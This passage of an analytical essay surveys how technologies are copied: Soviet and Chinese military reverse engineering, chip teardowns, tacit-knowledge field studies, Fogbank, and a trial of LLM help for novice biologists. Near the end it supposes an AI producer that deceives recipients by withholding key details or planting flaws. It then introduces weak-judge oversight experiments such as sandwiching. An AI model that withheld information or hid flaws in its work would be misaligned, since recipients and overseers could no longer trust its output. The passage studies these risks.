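Materials were also the main obstacle to copying the Rolls-Royce Nene, then one of the most powerful jet engines in the world. Britain sold the Soviet Union a batch of Nenes in 1946 and 1947. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau took some of them apart, and by 1948 Soviet factories were producing a copy, the RD-45, which powered early MiG-15 fighters. Measuring the engine was straightforward, but Rolls-Royce had made the turbine blades from a nickel alloy developed to withstand spinning at high speed in hot gas without stretching or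 cracking. Chemical analysis can determine what such an alloy contains, but not how to melt, forge and heat-treat it, and early Soviet engines wore out quickly while metallurgists worked on the problem. Klimov's bureau came to understand the engine well enough to develop a larger, improved version, the VK-1.

Copying the Sidewinder was a smaller task. This American air-to-air missile, which steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine, entered service in 1956. In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese fighters, and by the usual account one lodged in a MiG-17 without exploding. China passed it to the Soviet Union, where engineers had a copy, the K-13, in service by about 1960. Its designers had kept the missile cheap and simple, which made it easier to copy. A Soviet missile engineer later compared studying it to taking a university course. He and his colleagues already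 knew how infrared detectors and rockets worked, and they learned a better way to combine the two by studying the missile.

### Computers that stayed behind

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to base their main family of computers on IBM's System/360, which had reached its first customers in 1965. The first machines of the resulting *Unified System*, also called Ryad, appeared in the early 1970s. IBM had published manuals that defined what each instruction must do, and any machine that followed those definitions could run IBM's programs, so the designers did not need to reproduce IBM's circuits. Running existing programs on a machine was a demanding test of whether it followed the definitions.

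This gave the bloc a large library of software at little cost, because a copied program works exactly as well as the original. Hardware was harder to copy because factories struggled to make reliable disks, memory and circuits in quantity. By the time they could match one generation of IBM machines, IBM had moved on to the next. Copying had still not closed the gap when Weiss estimated the Soviet lag in the early 1980s.

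East Germany cloned the Z80, an American microprocessor of 1976, about four years after the original appeared. In 1988 its engineers presented the country's leader with a working one-megabit memory chip, roughly two years after Japanese firms had begun selling theirs by the million. East Germany never mass-produced the memory chip. Its engineers could make a few good chips, but a competitive factory has to produce mostly good chips consistently.

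### How to read a chip, and what the reading leaves out

The Z80 has a few thousand transistors in one layer of wiring. More recent chips have billions of transistors under a dozen or more layers, but people can still take them apart. In *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, Torrance and James described how their company, Chipworks, took chips apart when the leading ones had features of 45 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

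1. Technicians dissolve the package in acid, which leaves the silicon undamaged.
2. They strip the chip one layer at a time, by etching and polishing, and prepare a sample that exposes each layer. Every mixture of materials needs its own recipe, and a modern laboratory has more than a hundred. Since stripping destroys the upper layers, the work uses up several copies of the chip.
3. A microscope photographs each layer. Light is good enough for features down to about 250 nanometres, and anything smaller needs an electron microscope. Software stitches together thousands of images for each layer and lines the layers up.
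4. Engineers or image-recognition programs mark every transistor, wire and vertical connection. Dust and poor images cause mistakes, so automatic checks look for impossible features such as a wire that leads nowhere.
5. Software turns the marks into a *netlist*, a complete list of components and how they connect.
6. Experienced analysts rearrange the netlist into diagrams that a person can follow. Torrance and James say that this step is among those that need the most thought.

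The netlist describes the circuit completely but does not yet explain how it works. One team set out to understand a chip with built-in encryption and about 12,000 logic gates (small circuits that perform elementary operations). They mapped the whole chip twice and compared the maps to find errors. They also cut into a chip with a focused ion beam to change one connection, which let them read its protected memory. When given signals recorded from the real system, their simulation of the chip produced the same outputs.

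The team still had to find out what the encryption circuit did. They noticed a 56-bit register, and when they watched the simulation load keys into that part of the chip, they recognised the Data Encryption Standard, a published method that uses 56-bit keys. They could make sense of thousands of gates because they already knew the algorithm. If the designers had used one that no outsider had seen, the netlist would have been just as accurate but much harder to interpret. Swaminathan describes how a hobbyist group called Visual 6502 mapped the three layers of an older chip, a 1970s microprocessor. Researchers later used it to test whether standard methods of analysis could explain a device that people already understood.

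Neither a netlist nor an explanation of it would let anyone manufacture the chip. Torrance and James treat *process analysis*, the study of what a chip is made of and how it was made, as a separate job. Analysts cut through the chip, measure its layers under electron microscopes and identify the materials. They may find an insulating layer 1.2 nanometres thick, only a few atoms. But many combinations of temperature, gas, pressure and time might produce such a layer, and analysts cannot tell from the finished chip which one the factory used or how many batches it spoiled first. Nor can they learn from the chip how to design the machines that printed its patterns. A copyist needs those machines, the purified materials and people who can keep hundreds of steps within tolerance at once. With a netlist alone, a firm could at best commission the chip from someone who already had a suitable factory.

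Better imaging closes only part of this gap. IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs* reports that researchers in Switzerland used X-rays to map part of a 22-nanometre Intel processor in three dimensions, without stripping it layer by layer. The resolution was 14.6 nanometres, which left individual transistors blurred, and Dick James observed that the industry was already getting ahead of the technique. The Swiss group has since reached about 4 nanometres. James thought the best use might be to compare a whole chip with its original design and look for secretly added circuitry. That would be a valuable check on a dishonest factory, but if the same untrusted producer supplied both the chip and the design, even a perfect match would not rule out malicious circuitry in the design itself.

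### The argument that copying has become harder

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons are harder to copy than the early successes suggest. They say growing complexity has raised two barriers. A country now needs an advanced and highly specialised industry before it can use foreign designs at all. Much of the important knowledge is also tacit and spread among thousands of people in one organisation, so a country cannot get much of it from a stolen file or a single defector.

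The paper compares two rising powers, beginning with Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which drew on five decades of British experience and made existing battleships obsolete. Germany had been building modern battleships for little more than ten years, and its navy had neglected turbines and long-range gunnery. Within three to five years Germany had ships of the same kind, and some of their equipment was better. At the battle of Jutland in 1916 the two fleets were about equally accurate, with 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hitting their targets.

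China had far more help with its attempt to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth aircraft. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117, an earlier stealth aircraft that came down over Serbia in 1999, and recruited former employees of Western firms. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began, and the F-22 had taken about as long. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates that a J-20 cost $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 about $143 million. By those estimates, imitation saved at most 30 percent of the price, and it saved hardly any time.

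The J-20 was also the worse aircraft in 2018. Its sides and rear were easier to detect, and its intended engines were not ready, although China had spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. One of the intended engines exploded in a ground test in 2015, and engineers reportedly still had not found the underlying cause three years later. China also had trouble copying older designs. In 2004 it broke off a licence agreement with Russia so that it could build its own version of the Su-27 fighter. At one stage the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the originals. The J-15, which China copied from another Russian fighter, could take off from a carrier's ramp with only half its fuel or with only four missiles.

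Countries other than China have had these difficulties too. Japan had spent decades building weapons with American help, but its F-2 fighter performed no better than the F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much. Restarting production of the F-22, which ended in 2011, would have cost the United States about $10 billion, according to an estimate the US Air Force requested in 2017. The F-22 is the strongest of these comparisons because the United States had every drawing and already understood the underlying science.

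The Soviet effort to build quieter submarines shows that copying a technology can require equipment as well as information. A spy ring gave the Soviet navy details of how America made its propellers, but Soviet machine tools could not cut the blades accurately enough. The information became useful after the Soviet Union bought suitable machines in the early 1980s from a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Toshiba, in breach of export controls.

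Complexity is hard to measure, which is a problem for the argument. Gilli and Gilli count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. But by the Smithsonian's count, the B-29 of the 1940s already had 105,000 parts, and Tupolev copied it in two years. The number of parts may matter less than how closely they have to fit. Radar can detect a stealth aircraft if the heads of three screws stick out from its skin, even by less than an eighth of an inch. Software is also a better candidate for measuring complexity than the number of parts. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code and the F-22 about 1.7 million, and a reverse engineer cannot copy code by taking physical measurements.

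Germany and China also differed in how far behind they started, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity. Germany in 1906 was a leading industrial power whose steel and chemicals were in some respects ahead of Britain's. In the late 1990s, the only combat aircraft China had experience producing were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China would probably have taken longer to catch up than Germany even if aircraft had stayed simple. Separating the two effects matters less for judging what people could do with the products of far more capable AI than for the history of warfare, since those products might be both complex and far ahead of anything their recipients had made.

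### What critics replied, and Chinese engines since

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the achievement was impressive but that second place may be worth little. A stealth aircraft has to hide from its enemy's best radar, so small defects can cancel most of its value. They also pointed out that stealth had spread slowly although its theory was public. In 1962 a Soviet physicist published the mathematics of how shapes reflect radar waves, yet thirty years after the first American stealth aircraft entered service, no other country had an equal.

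Both sides have a point because they use different standards. Gilli and Gilli ask whether the copy matches the best weapon then in service. By that test the Tu-4 was not much of a success either, since jets were about to make it obsolete when it became operational in 1949. Farley's standard is closer to whether copying is worth attempting. Someone who wants a working bomber, drug or power plant may not care whether it is the best in the world.

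Some technologies have also spread faster than the argument would suggest. China quietened its nuclear submarines in roughly half the time the United States and the Soviet Union had needed, according to CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?*, which suggests that espionage helped. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from the research organisation MITRE, reports that the Chinese military devotes most of its technical effort to absorbing inventions from elsewhere through purchase, theft and reverse engineering. China has kept to this strategy for decades, which suggests that it does not usually fail.

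Engines have been the slowest part. China acquired the CFM56, a Western airliner engine, in the 1980s, and AIN (2008) reports that it was probably the starting point for the WS-10, a Chinese fighter engine. The WS-10 took so long to develop that the J-10, the fighter meant to use it, went into production with a Russian engine. Erickson (2011) identified turbine blades and the standardisation of production as the main weaknesses, and estimated that China needed another two to three years to fix them if nothing went badly wrong. In 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed at China's main air show had Russian engines.

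That has since changed. From about 2021 new J-20s flew with an improved WS-10, and in 2023 one flew with two WS-15s, the more powerful engine its designers had always intended for it. The Y-20B, a large Chinese transport aircraft, now has Chinese engines too. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* judges that the long campaign for home-made military engines "is bearing fruit", even though China has hardly any civil engine industry to support it. The growing use of Chinese superalloys in new engines is further evidence of progress. None of this shows that Chinese engines last as long or burn as little fuel as the best American ones, and air forces keep that sort of information secret.

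Outside assessments of Chinese air power as a whole have moved further. The Royal Australian Air Force now teaches its personnel that China "leads innovation rather than following", and points to two next-generation aircraft programmes that many observers had not expected. *China's Military Is Now Leading* (Roggeveen, 2026) likewise describes a change from imitator to leader. Gilli and Gilli claimed that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly, not that it was bound to fail, and thirty-odd years of work on one engine family fits that claim well. But their 2019 picture of a persistent gap is now out of date.

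A country that has the hardware may still not understand how its original makers use it. Major Derek Ecklebe of the US Air Force argues that Chinese writers credit advanced technology for American success with stealth, when that success came from combining stealth with every other part of an air campaign (reported in Military Times, *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons*, 2026). As an American officer, Ecklebe is not a neutral judge, and outsiders can only infer what Chinese planners believe from what they publish. Still, people who had learned about a technology mainly by studying the object could easily make this mistake.

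### The cases side by side

No single figure measures how far behind a copyist started. The table uses the number of years between the first flight or first use of the original and that of the copy. This can overstate the initial gap, because it includes the time spent copying. It can also understate the gap, because an intensive programme may produce one advanced machine in an otherwise backward industry.

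| Copy and original | Gap in years | Theory known? | Samples | Access to makers | Industrial base at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German battleships, from HMS *Dreadnought* | 3–5 | Yes | Some British instruments | A British turbine firm built a plant in Germany | Excellent steel, guns and chemicals, little experience of battleships | Equal or better in several respects |
| Tu-4, from the B-29 | 5 | Yes | Three flyable aircraft | None | Large aircraft industry, licensed Wright engines | About 850 built, with Soviet engines and guns |
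| R-1, from the V-2 | 6 | Yes | Many missiles and parts | German specialists | Short of suitable steels and instruments | In service by 1950 |
| RD-45, from the Nene | 3–4 | Yes | Engines bought from Britain | Limited | Lacked the turbine alloy | Mass production, then an improved version |
| K-13, from the Sidewinder | 4 | Yes | At least one missile | None | Established missile industry | Mass production |
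| Ryad, from the IBM System/360 | About 7 | Yes | Machines, manuals and software | Little | Weak electronics manufacturing | Worked, but stayed behind IBM |
| WS-9, from the Spey | About 30 from the licence | Yes | Engines and tools | Training in Britain | Weak in precision manufacturing | Production after long delays |
| J-20, against the F-22 | 12 | Yes | Stolen data and an F-117 wreck | Some former Western employees | Old Soviet designs, later heavy investment | Inferior in 2018, improved since |

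The industrial base explains more of the variation than the other columns do. Chinese engineers needed thirty years to produce the Spey, even with samples, tools and British instructors. Soviet engineers never spoke to anyone at Boeing, but they had a large aircraft industry that had recently built tens of thousands of warplanes, and they could fit an engine they already partly knew how to make. Political priority also differed. Stalin could order 900 establishments to drop other work, and their managers had reason to fear for their lives.

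Every entry in the theory column is "yes", so the column doesn't help compare the cases. The record therefore doesn't show what happens when a recipient has a working object but does not know the science behind it.

### Which cases get into the record

The table probably makes copying look easier than it is, because failures are less likely to be recorded and found. A bomber that flies over Moscow in front of foreign diplomats becomes famous, but a workshop that tries for four years to copy a valve and fails leaves a few papers in a closed archive. Suppose that 30 of every 100 attempts succeed, and historians hear of 90 percent of successes but only 30 percent of failures. They would know of 27 successes and 21 failures, and would conclude that copying works more than half the time.

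Governments also choose what to copy, and they would seldom have attempted objects that looked hopeless. Stalin had asked for B-29s before he ordered a copy, the Tu-4, and the decision to go ahead rested on reports from engineers who had flown and inspected the aircraft. When a team could not copy a part, it often used a substitute or bought one abroad, and the whole still counted as a copy. The record therefore doesn't count parts such as the Tu-4's tyres as failures.

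Gilli and Gilli's cases correct for some of this because they include disappointments, such as the J-15 and the Soviet propellers. But their selection is biased toward failure, since they chose the most demanding aircraft and ended their study in 2018, before the Chinese engine programmes had finished. A study of ordinary industrial goods would find far more successes. Historians never write about most of these either, because copying a rival's pump is normal business for a factory.

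### Gaps larger than any in the table

In the cases in the table, a copyist who did not understand a detail could reproduce it and move on. This works only if the copyist can observe every property that matters. A laboratory in 1945 could not have done so with a 45-nanometre processor from about 2007. The chip's features are too small for any light microscope, and the electron microscopes of the time would have shown only their shapes. The chip works because traces of other elements in the silicon change how it conducts electricity. Hardly anyone outside a few laboratories then knew that such traces mattered, and the first transistor was still two years away. The staff would not have known what to measure, and they could not have made the material even if they had. The method that copied the B-29 would therefore have failed on a product of about sixty more years of ordinary human progress.

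They might still have learned a great deal. A working sample proves that something is possible, which helps people decide what to work on, and it can guide research for decades. To reproduce it, they would have had to redo much of the intervening science with a few strong hints. The hints would help most where experiments are quick and cheap, and least where each trial takes months and the tools do not exist, as with turbine blades.

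The cases also suggest that a cooperative producer would have to supply more than a design or a perfect sample. The recipient also needs the alloys, the machine tools, and the machines that make those tools, back to something it can already build. Boeing had no reason to design a bomber around Soviet sheet metal, but an AI system could design an artifact for the tools its users have, accepting worse performance, and give them a series of intermediate machines to build and master first. No copyist in the table had a supplier like that, so their delays may overstate the difficulty of reproducing such a design. However, the recipients would have to trust more of the producer's work, because it would have designed their factory as well. Tupolev's method offers no protection against a planted flaw, since a team that copies every detail without knowing its purpose will copy the flaw too.

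## Field studies of knowledge that documents do not carry

Records of copied aircraft and engines seldom show which skills the engineers had to work out for themselves. Sociologists have studied such skills more closely by visiting small laboratories and asking scientists how they managed, or failed, to repeat one another's work.

The field studies took their central idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain and observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that Polanyi had a political reason to stress this. He feared state control of science, and if the know-how of research was too personal for a state to possess, only scientists could run science. Later researchers kept the idea without the politics. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's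 definition of tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter because a more patient or more capable author could write down what experts simply haven't, but better documents won't help if nobody can write the knowledge down.

Harry Collins, the sociologist behind the best-known field studies, distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in a 2010 book. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what someone could write down but hasn't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, don't realise the reader lacks it, or have never noticed that it matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is a skill of the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. Physicists can write down the mechanics of balancing, but a beginner still has to practise. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by taking part. Cycling through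 traffic requires it, because riders have to judge what drivers will do, and driving customs differ between countries. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) reports that Collins thinks of individuals as parasites on this shared knowledge.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. He found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, interviewed their scientists, and later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from. The laser suited his purpose because whether it worked was a clear test of whether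 the knowledge had been passed on.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried, some with unpublished reports. Apart from the inventors, the laboratories he studied learned to build one through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. He mapped twelve such transfers, and in four of them somebody had spent a longer period at the other laboratory. A government defence laboratory that he called Grimbledon helped most of the others in Britain. A Scottish university got help from American scientists, whom one of its members described as "still one of our family" because they had trained under the same supervisor.

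Contact often wasn't enough. First attempts after a visit tended to fail and lead to more visits. One British laboratory bought a commercial laser after failing to build its own. Another group, which entered the field too late to be included in the sample, built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built a TEA laser.

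In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the documents left out. The laser's circuit diagram shows a wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to that electrode. Someone with only the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which matches the diagram equally well, but the wire would then be too long and have too much inductance (opposition to a fast change in current) for the laser to work.

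The laboratories that gave help did not always know what mattered either. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried this found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. The universities also saw each other as rivals, and some scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything. One told Collins that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins estimated that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

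Collins acknowledged that a new, experimental field suited his argument unusually well, and he did not claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had been at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version, so good physicists could build one largely by themselves. Scientists had also written the early papers mainly to establish priority. A later article included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory was trying to follow it when Collins wrote, and had started by telephoning the authors. His study therefore shows that the usual kind of paper was inadequate, but not how well the fullest possible document would have worked.

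### A measurement that took twenty years to repeat

The quality factor, or *Q*, of a vibrating object measures how slowly it loses energy, so a struck bell with a high Q rings for a long time. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University reported values of up to $4 \times 10^8$ for sapphire at room temperature. The figure mattered to people planning gravitational-wave detectors, who needed mirrors with a very high Q. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement but could not get above about $5 \times 10^7$, and some Western scientists began to doubt the Russian results.

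*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how the Glasgow group learned to measure the Q of sapphire. The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times how quickly the vibration fades. Friction in the thread or clamp drains energy and makes the Q look too low. In the summer of 1998, members of the group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. In June 1999, when Chekhov visited for another week, the group finally measured a Q above $10^8$. One of its members soon repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

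The Glasgow physicists had been using steel piano wire, and Chekhov gave them fine Chinese silk thread. He hung the crystal on a much shorter loop than theirs and spent half as long pumping out air before each trial run. The thread needed a little grease, either lard or grease from the experimenter's skin, which Chekhov applied by running the thread behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose. Only some people's skin was suitable, and the Glasgow notebooks record a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease". Above all, the group learned patience from Chekhov, who would spend days making tiny adjustments before he believed a figure. They had been inclined to accept one after a morning of similar readings.

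The Russians had already published some of this. Their book on the method mentions pork fat and has a diagram with a very short suspension, but a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic, and there are no ordinary words for the right amount of fat. Most of this knowledge seems relational in Collins's later terms, since somebody who knew what the Glasgow group was doing wrong could have told them much of it. The feel for the right amount of grease is closer to a somatic skill. Taber, however, gives laboratory craft knowledge as an example of collective knowledge. If the knowledge is mostly relational, a better-informed author could write down much of it.

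The case also shows how much reproduction can depend on trust. Chekhov left a Russian crystal in Glasgow that was supposed to have a high Q. The group tried twenty suspensions over three weeks and never got above about $2 \times 10^7$. Chekhov then checked his notebooks and told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. They had still not seen a high reading in either country, but they went on believing him because they had watched him work. They were right, and otherwise they might have given up. But skill and an impression of integrity are poor protection against a producer who means to deceive. The measurement offered better evidence. Honest mistakes almost always make the Q too low, so a high reading is unlikely to be an accident, though Collins notes that faking one would be very easy. In July 1999 an Australian group also briefly reported an independent replication, using tungsten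 wire.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

If making a technology depends on tacit knowledge, a society could lose the technology when the people who know how to make it retire or die. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued in 1995 that this applies to nuclear weapons. The physics would survive in textbooks, but after a long period of disarmament a state that wanted weapons would have to repeat much of the original learning.

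MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws its evidence from history and from interviews with weapons designers. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about three experienced physicists and a similar number of younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Within three years his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American weapon from a spy, but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, even though it could draw on some twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. The designers interviewed at the American laboratories insisted that their computer programs did not replace judgement, and only a few dozen people in the country had the full range of experience.

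These comparisons have several weaknesses, most of which MacKenzie acknowledges. Each country had to build an industry to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon, so the total time does not show how long the design took. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union despite far greater personal contact, partly because it had less money and other parts of the government would not release skilled staff. The designers may have stressed judgement because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, although the minority who favoured a ban said much the same. Other countries' first tests also all seem to have worked. The clearest failures were the first two tests by Livermore, a second American laboratory that opened in 1952 with access to what Los Alamos had written down. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so these were not failed attempts to copy an existing design.

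Dennis concludes, more modestly, that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower and more expensive, with more early failures. That fits the record better than the idea that weapons can be uninvented. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament permanent, alongside changes to materials, institutions and the way people think about the weapons.

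The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so younger designers could no longer learn by testing their designs. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke have described how the weapons laboratories repaired the credibility of their knowledge after the Cold War. The laboratories came to rely more on simulation and on experiments without a nuclear explosion. If an institution can find a new basis for its confidence in this way, it may lose an old skill and still keep the technology. But it is harder to know whether the new basis is as good as the old one without the nuclear tests that would settle the question.

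### The makers who could not remake their own material

Fogbank is a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it and dismantled the factory in the early 1990s, then needed more to refurbish a warhead called the W76. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to produce it. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

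The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the usual difficulty of starting any complex production line, made harder by the retirement of experienced staff. But an article in a Los Alamos journal that year acknowledged that almost all the institutional knowledge had gone, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The Los Alamos article also helps explain how both accounts could be true. The original product depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, but the original makers did not know that it mattered, and modern purification removed it. The agency could therefore have kept every written instruction and still failed to make the material.

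Poor management makes it hard to say how much of the delay was due to lost knowledge. GAO reports that the agency opened its new factory about a year late and skipped its planned tests of the process in an existing pilot plant. The workers solved the problem, and the agency resumed producing Fogbank in the spring of 2008. But the workers had advantages that most people trying to copy a product lack, including surviving records and a clear standard for the finished material.

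### Three physicists and the open literature

The Nth Country Experiment seems at first to be a counterexample. In the 1960s, Livermore recruited three young physicists to find out whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, it chose them "not for their knowledge of nuclear physics but for their ignorance of the subject". They could use only unclassified information, and by 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

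The result is good evidence that capable outsiders can get as far as a design with explicit knowledge. But the physicists did not have to make anything, and most of the problems that delayed the Soviet and British programmes arose in production. The physicists could also describe an experiment to the laboratory's experts and receive an estimate of its outcome, help that a small country would have lacked. The experiment is therefore compatible with the history, and both fit the case of the Spey engine, where understanding the engine was not enough to reproduce it.

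### Novices at the bench

In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site tested whether AI systems could supply practical knowledge to beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) of the time, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked on five laboratory tasks without any human teaching. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

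Only 4 of the 77 people with AI help completed the sequence (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 and 12 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results therefore show no sign of the difference people expected from AI help, but they do not rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

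The AI group did get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they needed to see techniques performed. Over the eight weeks, people with AI help became less convinced that it was useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have been.

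A lack of tacit skill does not explain all the failures. Experts had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Participants did much worse at a task that required them to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, which is a matter of explicit knowledge. The AI models often got these details wrong, and the beginners could not tell. Beginners who used AI requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no better at requesting the right ones.

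AI help made a much clearer difference to work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI help raised beginners' accuracy on biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, and often brought them near or above expert performance. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. The newest model in the laboratory trial also came out well over a year ago, in August 2025, and a current model would make fewer of the factual errors that held people back. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

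### What a far more capable producer could change

None of the laboratories in these studies had help from a producer that was much more capable than they were and wanted them to succeed. Such a system could begin by writing down what experts leave unsaid, such as the length of every wire and why it matters. It could also report how many attempts its first success took and how many it still needs, as Collins suggests experimenters do, so that others know how long to persevere. This would convey most relational knowledge.

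But a producer can record only what it knows. According to an editorial in Nature, the hardest case is a detail that neither teacher nor pupil realised was important. Fogbank's impurity was such a detail. A more capable system might discover these details by varying each part of a process and seeing what changes. Such tests would also have shown that banister rail was good enough for the laser. A system that had worked everything out in theory without making the object could miss these details, just as people do. Even a perfect manual would do little to pass on somatic knowledge, since readers would still have to train their hands.

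Designing for crude tools avoids this problem by making the skill unnecessary. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", as Dennis recalls. Laboratories now buy a machine. An AI system could likewise supply equipment that does the delicate steps, which would remove the need for somatic knowledge of those steps and for some relational knowledge. But the recipients would then depend on whoever can build and repair the equipment, and they would still need skill to use it. Iraq bought much advanced machinery for its weapons programme, and Mackenzie and Spinardi note that its engineers still needed time to learn to operate it.

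Step-by-step coaching would come closest to what Chekhov did in Glasgow, where he watched the group work, changed small things and let them see the effect. An AI system with cameras could do this in thousands of laboratories at once. Coaching conveys relational knowledge that a manual misses, because the coach can see mistakes that the learner doesn't know to mention. It can speed up somatic learning but cannot replace practice. The Active Site trial tested only a weak form of coaching, in which participants typed questions and could upload pictures, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded any. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a coach that watches continuously.

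Collective knowledge is the hardest to supply. MacKenzie describes how weapons designers have to judge whether two devices built to the same design count as the same. They make this judgement as a group, and senior colleagues review each person's proposals. Taber reports that Collins thought machines lacked such knowledge. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of social convention from human writing, so they can probably pass on much of what existing communities know. But a radically new technology has no community of experienced users, and no manual, tool or coach can supply one. People would have to form one by using the technology, seeing it fail and comparing what they learn. If they all learned from the same AI system, they might also share its blind spots.

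All of these remedies assume that the producer is honest. The laser physicists easily withheld knowledge without lying, by answering every question and volunteering nothing, because a recipient cannot ask about a variable they have never heard of. As a precaution, a separate team could build the artifact from the system's instructions alone. If the team succeeds, the instructions are complete enough to produce a working copy, though the copy may still contain a planted flaw. If the team fails, it cannot tell whether the claim is false or its own skill is still too poor. The Glasgow group had the same difficulty in 1998.

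## Experiments in which a weaker judge assesses a stronger system's work

Researchers test how well people can judge work beyond their own ability by using questions to which the researchers know the answers. They show a stronger system's answer to a judge who could not reliably answer the question alone, then compare the judge's verdict with the correct answer.

The judge may lack information, as when the AI systems have read a short story and the judge has not, or it may see everything but lack skill, as when a small model grades a large model's program. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this experiment called *sandwiching*, in which the AI system's ability lies between the judge's and that of experts who know the right answer.

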